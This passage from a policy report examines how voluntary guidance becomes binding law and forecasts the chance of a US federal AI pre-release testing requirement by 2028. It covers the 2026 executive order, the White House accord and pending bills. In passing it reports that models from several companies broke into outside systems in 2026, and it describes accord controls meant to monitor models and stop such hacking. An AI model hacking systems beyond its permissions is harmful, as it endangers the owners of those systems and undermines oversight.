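Saurugger and Terpan tested three possible causes of hardening in EU law: a crisis, poor compliance with the existing norms, and determined backing from EU institutions or large member states. They scored each crisis from 3 to 6, giving one or two points each for threat, surprise and urgency.

| EU crisis | Severity | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Budget deficits, 2002 to 2005 | 3 | Softer rules |
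| Economic and financial crisis, from 2009 | 6 | Harder rules |
| Cyberattacks, 2007 and 2008 | 4 | More guidance, then directives in 2013 and 2016 |
| Migration, from 2015 | 6 | Mostly more soft law |

The most instructive case is migration, which had the highest severity score. Many member states were breaking the asylum rules, and the Commission, France and Germany all wanted binding commitments to share responsibility for refugees. Other governments, especially in Central Europe, refused, and the Commission fell back on recommendations. Saurugger and Terpan conclude that even all their factors together do not guarantee hard law, because the member states must also broadly agree. They assigned the scores knowing the outcomes, which if anything makes the mismatch between the two more convincing.

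American lawmaking has similar obstacles, which held up the grid statute for two years after the 2003 blackout.

Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 2026, attributes the difference mainly to levers, meaning powers the government already has over the people it is advising, such as budgets, audits and purchasing. The cases support a narrower claim, that a lever makes guidance binding on those subject to it but usually on no one else. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, for example, became binding only on federal agencies. Levers therefore tend to produce partial codification, and they have no effect until someone decides to use them, as the TSA's long delay with pipelines shows.

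### Six features compared

| Feature | Pattern | Example | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing legal authority | Rules arrive sooner | British genetic engineering regulations, 1978 | NHTSA could set a driving standard and has not |
| Trigger event | A stalled subject moves | Pipeline directives, 2021 | Most guidance that became law had no such event |
| Industry support | Lawmakers adopt an agreed text | Canada's privacy code | DNA sellers want a law and have none |
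| Change of government | Unfinished proposals stall | Self-driving proposals of 2020 and 2025 | President Trump made President Obama's NIST framework binding on agencies |
| Technical standard ready to cite | Product rules pass more easily | British device code | The EU adopted its AI Act before the standards existed |
| Kind of provision | Reporting and disclosure go first | Crash reports for automated cars | Automatic braking, a performance requirement |

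Legal authority has the clearest effect on speed. Of the 37 documents that became law at least in part, ten did so through a rule or order issued under powers the government already held or believed it held, with a median lag of three years. The other 27 needed new legislation, and their median lag was five years. But the faster route was less secure. The ten documents led to eight separate rules, and three of those were later rolled back, compared with three of the 23 that rested on new legislation. The only two rules that were eliminated entirely, on laboratory tests and AI safety reports, were both among the eight. These numbers are small, and most of the eight rules are recent, which may explain part of the gap. The numbers also leave out guidance that never became law, so they don't show whether authority makes a rule more likely.

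Trigger events get more attention than they deserve. Only seven of the 37 documents became law after one, even on a generous count that includes Watergate and the attacks on Estonia. An event can break a deadlock, as one did for the power grid, but only when a text is ready or an agency is prepared to act. It can also pass with little effect, as Mirai largely did in the United States.

Industry support helped most when companies had agreed on the wording before lawmakers saw it, as they had with Canada's privacy code but not with the American draft of 2015. Support was not necessary, however, since pipeline operators objected to the TSA's second directive and had to follow it anyway. It was also not enough on its own, as the power industry's own council began asking for enforceable standards in the 1990s and waited about a decade.

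The effect of an election on a rule depends on how far along the rule is. Four American proposals came out in the last five months of a presidential term: the two on self-driving cars, one on pipelines and one on AI safety reports. None has become a final rule. By contrast, the FAA issued its final rule on remote identification of drones in January 2021, in the last weeks of a term, and the next administration kept it. Statutes are even safer from a change of government. The main weakness of guidance in an election year is that the next government can ignore it without taking any action.

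A ready technical standard matters mainly for products, such as connected devices and brakes, that can pass or fail a test. Data protection law didn't need such tests, because regulators and courts can judge case by case whether a company used data fairly. The EU first tried to regulate AI without them, then had to postpone the main duties. A good standard can even prevent a rule, as at the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

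Reporting and disclosure duties tend to come first because a government can demand information before it knows what good performance looks like. The TSA ordered pipeline operators to report incidents two months before it ordered specific protections, and two of the three British device rules mostly require manufacturers to publish something. The provisions legislators leave out are often those that could keep a product off the market, such as the promise in the Seoul commitments not to deploy a dangerous model. But reporting and disclosure duties, though easy to impose, can also be easily removed or narrowed, as happened in 2025 to the AI safety reports and the crash-reporting order. Performance requirements do become law, but it took 8 years for braking, 39 for the grid and 37 for the 400-foot limit for drones.

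The cases cannot show which of these features matters most. Six yes-or-no features have 64 possible combinations, but merging the linked documents leaves only 51 results, from seven fields. The features also tend to occur together. Companies more readily accept a requirement that is easy to test, and an agency with authority has more reason to prepare a standard. The best comparison, between automatic braking and self-driving cars, still leaves several explanations open because the braking rule had several advantages at once.

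## What this implies for the AI guidance of 2025 and 2026

There is about a 25% chance that by the end of 2028 US federal law will require developers to test their most powerful AI models before release. This is the reference's own estimate, with a plausible range of 10% to 45%. American guidance that asks companies for something new has seldom become law so quickly, and President Trump, whose term runs to January 2029, opposes legislation. But several companies' models broke into outside systems in 2026, and the heads of Anthropic and Meta say their companies' voluntary promises are only a start.

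### What the documents ask for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models, which would work in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while they are still building the model.
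2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Only hacking ability counts in the first step, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the review. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The public knows little about what the officials designed. In November 2026, The Information published an article titled *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

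On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. The accord also seems to be called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* when describing the same meeting, signatories and four points.

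Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four points, which the accord calls layers:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
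- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the others

None of the layers sets a test that a model must pass before release. The September text also had no dates, but the White House published some in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* but adds that the consequences of missing one are unknown. The deadlines count as guidance because they have no penalty attached.

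On December 3 the Justice Department issued a nine-page memo on how prosecutors will judge companies' use of AI. It cites the accord on internal controls. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), companies should be ready to explain how they track risks, what their AI has permission to do, and how managers learn of incidents. The department wrote that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations". But prosecutors may give a company credit for a sound program even if the program failed to prevent misconduct. Keeping the accord's promises could therefore help a company under investigation, much as following the NIST Cybersecurity Framework helps a company sued over a data breach in Ohio.

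The Dumfries House Principles, also from early December, are the vaguest of these documents and would give a legislature little to copy. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them after King Charles III invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland. The signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, promise that models will be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people will stay in control. They also endorse fairness, prudence and human dignity. LaCasse describes the principles' legal force as unclear, but no reported term carries a penalty.

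The British government's code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025, is much more specific. Its 13 principles cover secure design, suppliers, testing, updates, and the disposal of old models and data. ETSI, the standards body, issued a technical specification based on it that April. The 2018 code for home devices also went through ETSI, and parts of three of its 13 guidelines became law five years after publication. On the same timetable, part of the AI code would become binding around 2030.

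The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models resembles these documents but is based on a law already in force. Signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. A company that refuses has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way.

| Document | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review, 2026 | Persisted | No binding rule requires it |
| White House accord, 2026 | Persisted | No binding rule contains it |
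| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Persisted | A loose entry, since a nonprofit wrote them |
| UK AI security code, 2025 | Persisted | Still voluntary |
| US Justice Department memo, 2026 | None | It explains how prosecutors apply existing law |
| EU general-purpose code, 2025 | None | It explains the AI Act |

The count of 60 documents excludes the AI guidance of 2025 and 2026. Adding the four that were scored would lower the share that became law from 62% to 58%, but only because they are new.

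### "Voluntary" can mislead

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes this as licensing in practice.

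Section 3(c) did not rule this out. It states only that section 3 creates no licensing power, and does not affect the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls. A developer that skips the review breaks no rule, but it may have to deal with an official who can take its product off the market. The people Parrillo interviewed described the same pressure in other industries.

The task force that oversees the accord has also sounded more like a regulator than its powers justify. Although no federal rule required AI companies to notify anyone of incidents, the task force's leaders told them in October that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

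The June episode does not change the order's score, because the department acted against one company and did not require testing from developers in general. But the episode does show that the scores can understate the pressure on a company, as they did for the Seoul commitments.

### A first step or a way to avoid a law

Liu asks whether the June order is a first step toward a statute or a temporary measure that the administration intends to keep in place. People involved in the accord disagree in much the same way.

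Some see the accord as a first step, and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Duball quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg using the same words. Smalley reports that the administration's hands-off approach has drawn criticism from the public and some Republican lawmakers.

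The case for avoidance rests on what the administration has said and done. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as if no further work were needed. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Basu reads the accord as Washington's decision to respond to a series of safety failures with self-regulation. Some supporters like the accord because it takes that approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

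Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI companies increasingly set the standards others use to judge their systems. If so, a later statute might adopt the companies' own standards, which is a problem for either reading. California's SB 53 already lets each developer choose its danger thresholds.

Stated intentions have been a poor guide to whether binding rules follow. In 2016 the Department of Transportation warned of binding rules for self-driving cars, most of which never came. The automatic braking pledge was meant to replace a rule, but the rule came anyway. The accord is also a weaker substitute for law than that pledge, because nearly the whole industry signed the pledge, while Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are missing from the accord.

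The avoidance reading fits the next two years better because a president who opposes a law can veto it. The first-step reading may fit the years after that, when a new president and Congress could reuse the guidance's text. Congress did this with the power industry's voluntary standards after 37 years.

### Bills before Congress

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill to set a federal AI standard. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

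Three other proposals, compared in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would give the government more power over AI developers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Gives the regulator these powers without setting binding federal safety standards | Revised; not law |
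| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for some harm that models cause | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the clause on state laws.

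Any of these bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. LaCasse describes the next Congress as led by Democrats. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and called consensus "elusive". In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress to act at once and create a separate AI regulator.

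### The chance of a testing law by the end of 2028

The question to forecast is whether, by December 31, 2028, Congress will enact a statute, or an agency will issue a final rule or general order, that requires developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities before release or submit them to someone else for testing. The requirement must be public and carry a legal penalty. It still counts if a court later annuls it. State laws, conditions on government contracts, orders to a single company and duties to publish a safety plan do not count.

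The 60 documents yield several base rates. Companies promised pre-release testing at the White House in July 2023, more than three years ago, so the last row of the table covers guidance of about that age.

| Comparison group | Became law at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All documents from 2023 or earlier, within 3 years | 10 of 52 | 19% |
| US documents from 2023 or earlier, within 3 years | 8 of 33 | 24% |
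| The same US documents, counting only new duties for companies | 3 of 33 | 9% |
| US documents not yet law after 3 years, within the next 2 | 4 of 22 | 18% |

The third row is the closest match, since a testing law would impose a new duty on companies. Its three successes are the children's privacy law, the pipeline directives and the short-lived reports on AI safety tests. The other five American rules in the second row reduced duties, adapted old standards or bound only federal agencies. Three cases are too few to rely on alone, so the forecast starts at 15%, between the third row's rate and those of the other rows.

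The next step adjusts for the six features that seemed to separate guidance that became law from the rest. It multiplies the odds by a set of factors, because multiplying a probability directly could push it above 100%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 15% chance gives odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. Each factor is a judgment about how this case differs from a typical one, because there are too few past cases to calculate it.

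| Feature | Position in late 2026 | Factor | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing legal authority | No general power to require tests, but presidents have used defense and export laws on AI companies | 1.2 | 17% |
| Trigger event | Models from several companies broke into outside systems | 2 | 30% |
| Industry support | Leading companies accept more rules but have not agreed on a text | 1.5 | 39% |
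| Change of government | Democrats lead Congress from January 2027, with the same president | 0.7 | 31% |
| Technical standard ready to cite | The NSA tests hacking ability in secret; other dangers have no agreed test | 0.8 | 26% |
| Kind of provision | Testing is harder to enact than reporting | 0.9 | 24% |

The factors multiply to 1.81. The final odds are 0.176 × 1.81 = 0.32, which gives a chance of 0.32 ÷ 1.32 = 24%, or about 25%.

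Trigger events get the largest factor even though only seven of the 37 documents that became law followed one. Most guidance never has such an event behind it, and this time several bills were already in draft. The factor may still be too high, because the table also counts company support for rules, which may come partly from the same incidents. The forecast ranges from 10%, if it starts from 9% and the trigger factor is only 1.2, to 45%, if it starts from 24% and the president turns out not to be an obstacle.

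The estimate can also be split by route. If Congress has a 40% chance of passing a qualifying bill, and such a bill has a 45% chance of becoming law despite the president's opposition, the chance of a statute is 18%. If no statute passes, the administration might still require testing by a general order, and an 8% chance of that seems fair. Together, the two routes give about 25%. Both calculations rely on the same person's judgment, so their agreement is weak support for the estimate.

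The president's attitude matters most on this route. The deadline falls three weeks before the next inauguration, so the next president will take office too late to help. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The most likely path is a clause in a larger bill that the president wants to sign. Congress restored drone registration through the annual defense act, and it should pass at least two more of those acts before the deadline. A bargain that gives companies relief from state laws in return for federal testing is also possible.

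### Events that would move the estimate

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window. The window closes around February 12, 2027. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability".

| Event | Estimate afterward |
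|---|---|
| President Trump endorses mandatory testing | 60% |
| An AI system causes deaths or a long failure of essential services | 45% |
| A testing bill clears a committee with several Republican votes | 40% |
| The task force recommends mandatory testing | 35% |
| A company misses the accord's deadlines without consequence | 28% |
| Congress passes an AI safety law without testing | 10% |
| No testing bill has passed either chamber by June 2028 | 10% |

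Missed deadlines would change the estimate only slightly. They would weaken the claim that companies can police themselves, but the deadlines are easy to meet, since a company can meet the most prominent one by hiring an auditor. A safety law that didn't require testing would lower the estimate because Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly, as with online privacy after 1998.

### Which provisions would come first

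The next figures are also this reference's own estimates. Each is the chance that a federal rule will require developers of the most capable models to comply with the provision by the end of 2028. One statute could contain several of these provisions.

| Provision | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents to the government | 40% | The task force is already building a reporting system |
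| Write, follow and publish a safety plan | 35% | Most leading developers already publish one |
| Test models before release | 25% | The forecast above |
| Hire an outside auditor | 20% | Six companies have promised to, but nobody has set standards for the audits |
| Get government permission before release | 10% | Legislators usually leave out powers to stop a product |

Incident reporting comes first, as it did for pipelines and automated cars. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary who is building the task force's system, wants early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). A president could make such reports mandatory by order, as President Biden did with test results in 2023, and a successor could end the requirement just as easily.

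Requiring a safety plan would take new legislation but would cost the large developers little, since California already requires one and New York will from January. The last row of this ranking is the weakest, because in June 2026 the government took two models off the market before any federal rule required developers to report an incident.
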